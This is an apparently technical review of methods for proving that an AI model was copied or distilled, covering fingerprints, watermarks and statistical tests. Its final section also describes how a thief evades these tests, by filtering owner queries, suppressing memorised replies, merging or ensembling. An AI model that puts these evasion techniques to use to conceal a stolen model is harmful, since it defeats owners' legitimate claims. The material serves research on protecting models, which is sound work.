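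Zhang and colleagues embedded up to 28 bits, enough for 268 million signatures, and identified the right customer every time in tests with 1,000 copies. A system that used every signature would be far less reliable, because a single wrong bit would point to another customer. If each bit had a 1% chance of error, about a quarter of all readings would contain at least one error. The coin-flip formula does not apply either, because an unrelated model responds to none of the triggers. Its reading is all zeros, which matches every zero in a customer's signature. Only the ones are evidence of copying, so a signature with few ones gives the owner a weak case.

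None of these methods can mark copies that people have already downloaded. Liu and colleagues point out that, for those copies, the owner has to rely on traits the model acquired in ordinary training.

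## How can a model without an embedded mark be recognised?

A suspect model that behaves like the owner's may be the same model, a derivative made by fine-tuning, merging or compression, or an independent model trained on similar data. A model fingerprint has to distinguish copies and derivatives from independent models, but some fingerprints recognise only exact copies. How much an owner can show depends on whether the evidence comes from the suspect's weights, its token probabilities or only its finished answers.

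### Comparing weights and hidden states

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the obvious test is to measure the distance between the two sets of weights. But a thief can rewrite the weights without changing what the model does. If a model multiplies by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$, with no other step between them, anyone can insert an invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse:

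$$(BR^{-1})(RA) = BA$$

Someone can alter two of a model's weight matrices without changing their product. HuRef, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, therefore compares products of certain weight matrices instead of single matrices. *Independence Tests for Language Models* treats HuRef as the closest earlier work but describes rearrangements that evade it.

REEF, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues published in 2025, compares hidden states. The owner feeds the same texts to both models and records the hidden states in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After subtracting the average from each column, the owner computes the centred kernel alignment, which in its simplest form is

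$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\;\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged version of the other. The two models can also have different widths. HuRef and REEF both produce a similarity score, so the owner still has to find out how high unrelated models score.

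### A p-value from reordered units

*Independence Tests* avoids that problem by calculating how often chance alone would produce the resemblance. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independent random weights. The calculation relies on a symmetry between hidden units in the same layer. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. Random initialisation and the usual training methods treat all units in a layer alike, so training was equally likely to produce the owner's units in any order.

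Suppose a layer has three units with one weight each. The owner's weights are 2, −1 and 5, and the suspect's are 2.1, −0.9 and 4.8. The squared distance between them is 0.06, while the five other orderings of the owner's units all give squared distances above 16. If the models were independent, each of the six orderings would be equally likely to fit best, so the probability that the actual ordering fits best would be one in six.

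A real layer has thousands of units, so there are far too many orderings to try all of them. The owner instead compares the actual ordering with random ones, as Alice does with her training data. With 99 random orderings, the smallest possible p-value is again 0.01, which is too weak for screening many models.

A shortcut gives much smaller p-values. The owner pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. In a derivative, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. Between independent models the pairing is a random shuffle, so the rank correlation between the positions of paired units follows a known distribution. The owner can therefore calculate the p-value from a formula and combine the results from all layers.

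The researchers tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The shortcut gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, many of them below $10^{-307}$. Llemma, one of the related models, was fine-tuned on a further 750 billion tokens. In the published comparisons of Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.98.

To check that similar data would not cause a false accusation, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Across four stages of training, the exact tests gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93. Comparing outputs would have been less reliable, because the predictions of CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, differ more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two independent models do.

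The guarantee against false positives requires the symmetry only in the owner's model, so it holds whatever the suspect's developer did. A thief can still hide a copy by reordering its units, so a more robust version of the test pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal signals that any reordering should change together, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version has no exact guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It also works on models with different designs and can locate copied parts. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably kept when cutting that model down to Llama 3.2 3B.

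Neither version can distinguish a parent and its derivative from two derivatives of a common ancestor. Both also classify a model distilled from another model's outputs as independent, because it started from its own random weights.

### An ellipse in the outputs

The subspace that contains a language model's outputs can help identify the model, but anyone who recovers the model's last layer from token probabilities can imitate that subspace. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a further constraint that is much harder to copy.

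Just before the last layer, almost every current language model rescales its hidden state to a fixed length. Let $\hat{x}$ be the rescaled state, with its length set to 1 for simplicity. The model stretches each number by a learned factor in $\gamma$, adds a learned shift $\beta$, and multiplies by the last layer $W$ to get the logits:

$$z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

All vectors of length 1 form a sphere. Stretching, shifting and rotating the sphere turns it into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional counterpart of an ellipse. Every output of the model lies on this ellipsoid.

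To check an output, the owner reverses these steps and measures the length of the result. For example, a model might have only two dimensions, with a $W$ that changes nothing, a $\beta$ of zero and stretching factors of 3 and 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length exactly 1, so the output lies on the ellipse. The output (2.0, 0.8) becomes (0.67, 0.8), which has length 1.04, so another model must have produced that output.

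Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open-weight models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss). They first adjusted each output to fit the other models' subspaces, so that only the ellipse could identify its source. The model that had produced the output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check needs only a single set of next-token probabilities, and it even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

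This precision makes the ellipse a test of whether two models are the same. Retraining the last layer changes the ellipse, and altering the outputs moves them off it, so Finlayson and colleagues do not call it a fingerprint. However, the ellipse depends only on the final scaling and the last layer, so a derivative that leaves both untouched should still pass. The plain subspace may be more useful for detecting derivatives in general. Yang and colleagues tested a method that compares subspaces. At a false positive rate of 3%, it detected 94% of one model's derivatives and 83% of another's. With only the 20 highest scores per token, it did little better than guessing.

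Forging an output on a closed model's ellipse seems to require working out the ellipse first. Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, and in $d$ dimensions the number rises to

$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

For a width of 4,096, finding the ellipse requires about 8.4 million outputs, compared with just over 4,096 for the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's price, it would cost over $16 million. Fitting the ellipse is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, they estimate that the fitting would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against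 taking the figure literally.

These obstacles are weaker than those in cryptography, and a faster method may exist. They don't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can compute the ellipse from the weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could then determine whether a provider's model had produced a harmful output. This would require the output's log-probabilities, which few commercial services return.

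### The order of the training data

Token probabilities also make it possible to sharpen the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which Alice looks for traces of her training order in Bob's model. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so she divides the probability that Bob's model gives each training example $x_i$ by the probability from an unrelated reference model. She then computes the rank correlation

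$$\rho\left(\log \frac{p_{Bob}(x_i)}{p_{ref}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the position of the example in her training run. If Bob's model is independent of that run, the correlation again follows a known distribution, so Alice can calculate tiny p-values without reshuffling anything.

Each example provides very little evidence, so Alice needs many. If the correlation were 0.02, she would need about 79,000 examples to reach a p-value of $10^{-8}$. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six cases. As a control, they compared the training order of one Pythia model with the probabilities from another that had been trained independently on nearly the same data, and found almost no correlation.

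If Bob's service returns only text, Alice can estimate the probabilities from its predictions. If she has only text that Bob has published, she can split her training data into consecutive segments and count how many of Bob's phrases occur in each. A model derived from hers should repeat more from the later segments. This method needs no retraining, unlike the version that works with a few hundred tokens, but it takes several hundred thousand tokens.

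### Using only the suspect's answers

Many services return only text. Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, tests whether samples of answers from the suspect model and a known model come from the same distribution. TRAP, by Gubri and colleagues, uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the owner's model give an answer picked at random in advance. Both were built to recognise one exact model, so either test can miss a fine-tuned copy.

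The counterfactual prompts of Wu and colleagues are meant to work on derivatives too. The owner asks the suspect 20 multiple-choice questions and counts how often it picks the unlikely letter. They tested this on four source models, each with 9 to 16 derivatives and 8 to 11 independent models. The average rate for each source model ranged from 43% to 68% among derivatives and from 10% to 31% among independent models.

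Wu and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. The counterfactual prompts had an AUC of 1 for three of the source models and 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, while TRAP averaged 0.79. TRAP did at least as well when they queried an unmodified Llama 3 8B through a commercial service. It got the expected answer 45% of the time from that model and never from three unrelated ones. The counterfactual prompts got the expected answer 29% of the time from Llama 3 8B and at most 12% of the time from the unrelated models.

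An AUC of 1 on a small set of models is limited evidence that false accusations are rare. Suppose an owner fixes a threshold in advance and none of nine independent models exceeds it. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 28%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the nine would exceed the threshold.

Yang and colleagues propose a method, TOPF, that uses probabilities even though the suspect returns only text. The owner sends 20 ordinary questions and calculates how probable each token of the answers is under the owner's model and under three unrelated reference models. Text from a derivative should look more familiar to the owner's model than to the others. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a vector $\bar{z}$, and the owner compares it with the typical vector $c_m$ of each model:

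$$\text{score} = p_s \cos(\bar{z}, c_s), \qquad p_s = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos(\bar{z}, c_s)}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa \cos(\bar{z}, c_m)}}$$

Here $s$ is the owner's model and $\kappa$ controls how sensitive the score is to differences. With $\kappa = 10$, a similarity of 0.8 to the owner's model and 0.5 to each reference model gives a score of 0.70. If the similarity to all four models were 0.8, the score would be only 0.20. General resemblance, such as that caused by similar training data, therefore contributes little to the score.

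Yang and colleagues compared several methods on three models that write out their reasoning and three that normally do not. They list 58 public derivatives of these models. For each model, the derivatives of the others seem to have served as the unrelated suspects. The table gives the range of detection rates at a false positive rate of 3%.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Queries | Reasoning models | Standard models |
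|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | None | 91–92% | 89–90% |
| REEF | Hidden states | None | 73–92% | 49–90% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 125 | 33–37% | 37–43% |
| TRAP | Text | Few | Search failed | 51–74% |
| TOPF | Text | 20 | 89–93% | 54–100% |

Model Equality Testing has low figures partly because it is meant to detect that a fine-tuned model has changed. TOPF performs nearly as well as the methods that need access to the suspect model's internals, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where it detected 54% and TRAP detected 74%. TOPF also failed on a merged model, which scored lower than most unrelated models.

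An owner in a real dispute has to choose the threshold before seeing the result. When Yang and colleagues set the threshold on one group of suspect models and applied it to another, 82% to 96% of TOPF's verdicts were correct. They recommend using the method as supporting evidence rather than definitive proof.

### Image models that repeat themselves

An image generator normally draws different pictures from the same prompt when the random noise at the start changes. For a few prompts it draws almost the same picture every time, often because it has memorised a training image. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, use these prompts as a fingerprint. They generate $K$ pictures from a prompt and average the similarity $s$ over all pairs:

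$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

An owner can find such prompts among the training examples with unusually low error. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues picked them from public lists of prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images. If the suspect model's weights are available, the owner can also feed it artificial prompt embeddings. The owner optimises these by gradient descent on the original model so that different starting noise leads to nearly the same latent code after the first few denoising steps.

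The test takes 16 queries, with four pictures for each of four prompts. The owner compares the suspect model's average similarity with that of 50 ordinary prompts on the original model and accepts a match if the p-value is below 0.0001. For example, if ordinary prompts averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the suspect model's average would have to be about 0.30. Three fine-tuned derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 all met the p-value threshold, with values of $6.5 \times 10^{-8}$ or less.

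A p-value that passes the 0.0001 threshold shows only that the pictures are more alike than ordinary prompts would make them. An independent model that had memorised the same widely copied photograph could also pass, so the threshold is not the false positive rate. Huang and colleagues partly address this by testing four small models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds. Although all four were trained on the same 500 pictures ten times as often as on the rest, each fingerprint clearly matched only its own model.

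There is little evidence from full-sized models. With text prompts, Huang and colleagues compared only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. With embeddings, they tested four models but could compare only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DeciDiffusion with each other, because no other pair accepts the same kind of embedding.

DiffIP (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to REEF. It compares the internal representations of two diffusion models during denoising, so the owner needs access to the internals of both.

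### When the provider may have swapped the model

An auditor may also need to recognise a model to check that a provider is still using it. In *AuthPrint*, Yao and Juarez consider a provider who passes an audit with one image generator and then replaces it with a cheaper one. The provider has an incentive to make the replacement's images pass as the original's, and can still use the original to practise imitating it.

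During the audit, the auditor queries the original model many times and secretly picks a few pixel positions at random. The auditor then trains a network $R$ to report the values of those pixels when it sees a whole picture. In principle this is trivial, because the answers are in the picture. In practice the network learns from the original model's pictures only, and it makes larger errors on pictures from other models. The auditor later accepts a picture $x$ as genuine if the error on the $l$ secret pixels $x_s$ is below a threshold:

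$$\frac{1}{l}\,\|R(x) - x_s\|^2 < \tau$$

The terms are reversed here, so a false positive is a substitute's picture that passes as genuine. Yao and Juarez set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine pictures. With 16 or 32 secret pixels, almost no substitute pictures passed for StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces or cats. The substitutes had the same design as the original and differed only in the amount of training data or in how the developers had varied that data, so the test identifies a specific model rather than a family of models. Providers with full access to the original model who did not know the secret pixels or the network could not forge pictures that passed.

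The method worked less well when five earlier versions were used in place of Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though all the pictures came from a single prompt about a Japanese café. A larger network and more training pictures, up to 512,000, improved the results. That many queries may be feasible in an official audit but not for an ordinary customer.

One failed picture is not enough to accuse a provider, because 5% of genuine pictures also fail. Ten pictures give much better evidence if their errors are independent, since an honest provider would then have five or more failures in fewer than one in 10,000 ten-picture tests.

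## Can an owner show that another model was trained on its outputs?

A student model distilled from a teacher's answers has its own weights and may have a different architecture. Tests that compare weights therefore classify it as independent, and Liu and colleagues rate fingerprints in the weights as typically weak after distillation. The student has usually learned from other text too, so its behaviour only partly reflects the teacher's. The owner has a much better chance of showing the connection if the teacher's answers carried a watermark.

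### A watermark that passes to the student

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student model can inherit a red–green text watermark from its teacher. They call such a watermark radioactive because it contaminates models trained on watermarked text. The teacher favours the green tokens, and a student trained on its text comes to favour them slightly too.

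The inherited bias is faint. In their main experiments, the key gives every pair of preceding tokens its own green list, so the student learns to favor green tokens only after pairs it saw in training. The owner therefore has to test the student on pairs it is likely to have seen. If she has access to the student's weights, she feeds it watermarked text from the teacher and records which token it predicts at each position. If she can only query the student, she sends it the teacher's questions and scores only tokens that follow pairs common in the teacher's text.

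Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Llama 1 7B, on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers generated by the teacher, a chat version of Llama 2 7B. They varied how much of this data was watermarked.

| Did the owner keep the answers used in training? | Access to the student | Watermarked share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weights | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Yes | Queries | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
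| No | Weights | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
| No | Queries | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

Such small p-values are possible because the owner scores so many tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and she scores 225,000 predictions, a rise from 25% green to about 25.4% is enough for a p-value of $10^{-5}$. With so many tokens, a small error in the method can also produce a false accusation. For example, a student may repeat phrases from a watermarked prompt, and the green tokens in them count as evidence. In the query-only test, the average p-value for models not trained on watermarked data was below $10^{-30}$ before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeats. Afterwards it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

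The watermark's trace weakens with further training. When 10% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the typical p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. These experiments cover only fine-tuning. In pre-training, the same answers would be a far smaller share of the data.

### Paraphrasing and neutralising

A developer who expects a watermark can try to remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained student models on 200,000 question–answer pairs and tested three removal methods. The simplest is to paraphrase the training data with another model. The other two first estimate the watermark's rules by comparing the student before and after training to find which tokens became more likely after each common phrase. Targeted paraphrasing then avoids those tokens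 when rewriting the data. Neutralisation leaves the data unchanged and lowers those tokens' logits when the trained student generates text.

The table gives median p-values for Llama 7B as the student. SynthID-Text is the watermark that Google uses in Gemini.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Tokens scored | No removal | Plain paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
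| Red–green | 0 | 3,000 | $10^{-81}$ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Red–green | 1 | 30,000 | $10^{-78}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Red–green | 2 | 1 million | $10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | $10^{-13}$ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | $10^{-28}$ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Targeted paraphrasing left no sign of the watermark. Pan and colleagues conclude that neutralisation removes it just as thoroughly while preserving what the student learned, but their figures support the claim about removal less well. In the first row of their results, the p-value under neutralisation fell from 0.08 at 1,000 tokens to 0.01 at 3,000. If that trend continued, scoring 30,000 tokens would give the owner a p-value of around $10^{-12}$.

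The last row matters more in practice, because the student inherited no detectable watermark even without an attack. Longer contexts give the student too many separate rules to learn, and the red–green watermark was also undetectable in the student when it used three preceding tokens. Pan and colleagues prompted the students with general web text, so a test using the teacher's own questions might have found more.

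Claude's new watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the choice of each word depends on a key and "a few words that come before", but doesn't give the number, so it is unclear whether student models would inherit the watermark. Anthropic announced it in August for future models, to comply with the EU AI Act, so answers collected in the distillation campaigns earlier that year don't carry it. The watermark is also sparse in code, one of the campaigns' main targets, because code leaves few arbitrary choices.

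### Marks designed for distillation

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose words according to how well a student will learn the mark from them. Despite the title, this is a watermark. The method adapts antidistillation sampling, but aims to give the student a preference for green tokens instead of making it worse. A small proxy student gives each token $v$ a probability $q_v$, and the teacher raises or lowers that token's logit in proportion to

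$$\Delta_v = q_v\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v \in G] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{u \in G} q_u$$

where $G$ is the green list and the indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones. This is the rate at which the proxy's total green probability $L$ grows when the logit of $v$ rises. Suppose $L$ is 60%, and the proxy gives "so" 50% and "hence" 1%, both green. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.004. An ordinary red–green watermark would boost both equally and produce more odd words.

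To test a student, the owner measures its average green probability $g$ over $n$ contexts. With half the vocabulary green, the p-value is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If $g$ is 55%, 1,000 contexts give a p-value of 0.007 and 10,000 give about $10^{-22}$. On school mathematics, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the new method reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary watermark. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for an accusation. Xu and colleagues used a stronger mark when they tested students trained on partly marked data, and with that mark the teacher answered only 52% of the questions correctly. They expect providers to mark only the answers to suspicious accounts.

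The private patterns of meaning in *The Shape of Ownership* can also pass to a student model. When 50 of 1,000 distillation queries were mathematics questions, the marked domain, 57 of 100 test answers contained a pattern, above the threshold of 22. The count rose to 93 with 800 mathematics questions and was zero with none. The mark can therefore transfer through a small number of queries, but only if the student's developer asks about the marked domain.

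A student model can pick up a mark even if it never sees the teacher's text. Some developers let the student write its own answers and use another model only to grade them, as some of the prompts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to do. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) hides the mark in the grades. The grader secretly adds 5 points out of 100 to good answers that make one of two arbitrary choices, such as between two styles of quotation mark or two ways of solving a geometry problem, and subtracts 5 from good answers that make the other. After reinforcement learning on grades with four such preferences at once, the share of the student's correct answers that made the favoured choice rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, with little effect on ability.

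The test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 models from other families. With a sample of 40, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 7%. Li and colleagues also set each threshold using 100 unmarked models from the student's own family, which an owner in a real dispute would rarely have. The mark was still detectable after ordinary further training, but reinforcement learning aimed at removing it cut the effect on the largest student to 1.8 points.

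Image watermarks tend not to pass from one latent diffusion model to another. *BitMark* (2025) cites the explanation that the encoder and the repeated adding and removing of noise wash them out. Its own watermark, designed for models that generate an image piece by piece, was detectable in 99.7% of pictures from a student model of the same design trained on its outputs, at a false positive rate of 1%. *SERUM* (2026) then introduced a watermark that does pass between diffusion models. At the same false positive rate, it was detected in 77% of pictures from a fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 52% when the student was trained with LoRA.

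### What CREDIT certifies

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, offer a test with guaranteed error rates. The owner adds random noise to the model's embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes its answers. She then runs the same inputs through her model and the suspect, and estimates the mutual information between the two sets of embeddings:

$$I(U;V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(U,V)}{p(U)\,p(V)}\right]$$

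This is zero if one model's embeddings reveal nothing about the other's. The noise limits how high it can go, to $\beta = n\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ for $n$ inputs, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Delta$ the largest distance between two embeddings. The owner declares the suspect a copy if the estimate exceeds

$$\tau = \beta\left[1 - \rho\, e^{-Q\beta/(\eta d n)}\right]$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries the thief supposedly made, $d$ is the size of an embedding, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are constants between 0 and 1. The guarantee is that both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as $n$ grows.

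However, the proof assumes that independent models score below $\tau$ on average and extracted ones above it. It accounts for random error in the estimate, but not for the possibility that an honest competitor's model resembles the owner's. In the experiments, a copy scored about 2.29 and an independent model about 0.05, which is surprisingly low for two models that do the same job. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on ten equally common classes must agree on at least 90% of pictures, and that agreement alone implies mutual information of about 1.8. Either the estimate misses most of the resemblance or the independent model had learned a different task. *CREDIT* does require an independent model to have unrelated training data, which a competitor's model may not have.

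The guarantee is also loose. For the 1,000 inputs used and a threshold halfway between those two scores, the proof, with its stated constant, guarantees only that each error rate is below about 76%. Guaranteeing error rates below 1% would take about 40,000 inputs. On a standard image dataset, the method still separated copies from independent models perfectly, while four older methods had AUCs of 41% to 80%. The tests covered image and graph classifiers and a small word-embedding model, but no modern generative model. The owner also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which chat services do not normally return.

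### When a model gives the wrong name

Without a watermark, the owner has to rely on resemblance between the two models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes DistillTrace, which measures how confident the owner's model (the teacher) is in the suspect model's answers and compares this with its confidence in answers from independent models. The comparison corrects for easy questions, on which every model agrees, but it cannot fully correct for a suspect that learned from similar data without copying the teacher.

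A more striking sign is output that names another company as the model's maker. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models. Answers from five models named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Those naming Anthropic included answers from Mistral and Allen Institute for AI models. Answers from Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which distillation from a major rival would not explain.

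*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses such slips to measure distillation. Under its strict scoring, 32% of the samples from Alibaba's Qwen-Max were related to Claude, and the paper infers that Qwen-Max had absorbed Claude's safety training. But Phi-4, which its developers openly distilled from GPT models, did not score highest, and the paper acknowledges that some slips are hallucinations.

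A model may say that OpenAI made it even if no one queried OpenAI's service to train it. People have posted many chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on a crawl of the web learns to continue such text. If "Who made you?" is often followed by "OpenAI" on those pages, the model will tend to give that answer unless its developer trains it to give another. When models supply links to another company's service, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) similarly traces the error to general training data that mentions popular services.

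How strongly a wrong developer name suggests distillation depends on how much more often distilled models give one than other models do. Suppose 60% of models distilled from a certain teacher name the teacher's developer as their own, and 20% of other models do too. An investigator who thought distillation 25% likely should raise that to 50% if the model names that developer. Nobody has measured these two rates for current models. A correct name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can easily train a model to give it.

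Shared phrasing is even weaker evidence, because many models have the same habits. Anthropic notes that AI models in general overuse the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't X, it's Y". A student model can pick up such a habit from any of them or from the web, so the habit can't be used to identify one teacher.

### Traces and account logs

Account logs record which accounts asked what and when, and can link those accounts to a company. They are evidence that someone collected the model's answers, but not that anyone trained a model on them. An inherited watermark is evidence of training, but the developer may have collected the watermarked text from the web, where customers publish answers, without knowing its source. That would be an unlikely explanation if watermarked text made up a large share of the training data, but an owner cannot determine the share from the watermark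 test's p-value alone.

Watermarks and memorised answers are much stronger evidence together. If the owner has kept the answers sent to suspected accounts, she can test the student on them. When 5% of the training data was watermarked and they had access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues got a p-value of about $10^{-6}$ if the student had used only 0.1% of the stored answers, and below $10^{-30}$ if it had used 10%. The test can therefore work even when the logs mix a distiller's traffic with that of many ordinary customers. They found that without a watermark, tests for memorised answers worked only when the owner had both the stored answers and the student's weights.

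A provider could also use a separate watermark key for suspected accounts. Text published by other customers would not carry that key's watermark, so a trace of it in a student model would suggest that the model was trained on those accounts' answers. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains no information about users or organisations, so it does not work this way.

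## How can a stolen model escape identification?

A thief who offers a stolen model as an online service controls everything between a customer's question and the answer. The thief can change the weights, choose how the software picks each token, refuse some inputs and alter outputs before returning them. The claimant usually sees only the final outputs.

Changing the weights can erase a memorised reply or a message stored in the weights, though large changes also damage the model. In *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made small changes across an image classifier's weights. These changes cut the recognition rate for Uchida and colleagues' watermark from 100% to 69% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

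Controlling how tokens are chosen helps a stolen model evade tests that expect a particular reply, because the service no longer has to return the model's most likely answer. Filtering inputs helps against queries that no ordinary customer would send, and altering outputs can disturb faint patterns in text or pictures. These three measures leave the weights unchanged, so they offer no protection if the claimant can inspect the weights.

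### Blocking the owner's test queries

Developers of ownership tests have mostly checked that their methods survive ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning on new data or a different system prompt. An adaptive evaluation is stricter because the attacker knows everything about the method except the owner's secret. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaluated ten methods this way in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, using chat models with about one to eight billion parameters. They assumed the thief has the weights but no other model of equal quality, since a thief who had one would not need the stolen model.

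Researchers have found four weaknesses in methods for identifying stolen models. Two of them affect memorised replies, which an owner trains into a model to recognise it later. The owner usually looks for an exact reply, so the thief only has to stop the service from returning the model's most likely answer. Doing this for every question would spoil correct answers too. But a model is usually far more certain of a memorised reply than of an ordinary one, so the service can limit this to cases where the model is unusually certain. The owner could train the reply in more weakly to make the model less certain of it, but later fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

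The third weakness is unnatural queries. Strings of tokens found with gradients look like gibberish, and a thief can use even a small language model to distinguish them from real customers' messages by their high perplexity. The thief loses almost nothing by refusing them, and the refusals aren't suspicious in themselves, because providers can use similar filters against jailbreaks. TRAP and the counterfactual prompts of Wu and colleagues also rely on such strings, so they probably share this weakness.

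The fourth weakness affects watermarks that bias the choice of words. These watermarks leave the same pattern in many answers, so a thief who has the weights can study and counteract it. Nasery and colleagues also found the pattern outside the domain the owner chose for it. When they had a marked model continue ordinary English words, about 35% of the texts showed the watermark at a p-value below 0.01.

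| What the owner looks for | Methods | Test queries that fail under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised reply to a secret query | Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, ImF, FPEdit | 100% |
| A made-up fact about a fictional novel | EditMF | 94% |
| A set reply to a string found with gradients | RoFL, ProFLingo, MergePrint | 100% |
| Biased word choice in one domain | Domain-specific watermark | 65% |

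The model loses less than 10% of its accuracy on four benchmarks under most of the attacks, and less than 5% under several. RoFL and ProFLingo are fingerprints, and the other eight methods are watermarks.

The figures of 100% depend partly on how strictly the claimant compares replies. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack defeated every query when the claimant compared the first tokens exactly, but only 38% of queries when the claimant searched the whole answer for the secret word. A stronger attack raised the 38% to 100%. Against Chain & Hash, the attack reached 95% when the claimant accepted the reply anywhere in the answer, and against FPEdit it reached about 90%.

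A success rate of 95% may not be enough for the thief. The test of Chain & Hash used 128 secret queries, so the stolen model still gave the expected reply to about six. If an unrelated model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each expected reply, its chance of giving six or more would be about five in a billion.

The same reasoning applies to the domain-specific watermark. The attack raised the median p-value of a single answer from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.05, and the model lost 8% of its accuracy. But 35 of 100 answers still had a p-value below 0.01, while an unrelated model would average one such answer. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a claimant could combine the evidence from many answers, but warn that a thief who works out which domain carries the watermark could block questions about it.

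### Mixing the stolen model with others

Merging combines the weights of two models into one. If both models descend from the same base model $W_0$, a simple merge is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,(W_{stolen} - W_0) + (1-\alpha)(W_{other} - W_0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the merge halves every change the owner made to embed a watermark. A memorised reply can survive this if it remains the most likely answer. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, merged watermarked models with clean ones at shares between 40% and 60%. In one case, an even split removed the watermark completely, while the other ratios did not remove it at all. A thief who doesn't know the secret query can't tell which ratio has worked.

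Their own attacks keep the models separate and combine the models' predictions in an ensemble. At each step, each of three models lists its 20 most likely tokens, and the software normally keeps only tokens that appear on at least two lists. Suppose a secret query makes the stolen model almost certain to answer "heron", while the other two models would begin with "I" or "Sorry". Only the stolen model lists "heron", so the software drops that token. In a second version, each model writes a whole answer, then votes for whichever of the other models' answers has the lowest perplexity. The software returns the answer with the most votes.

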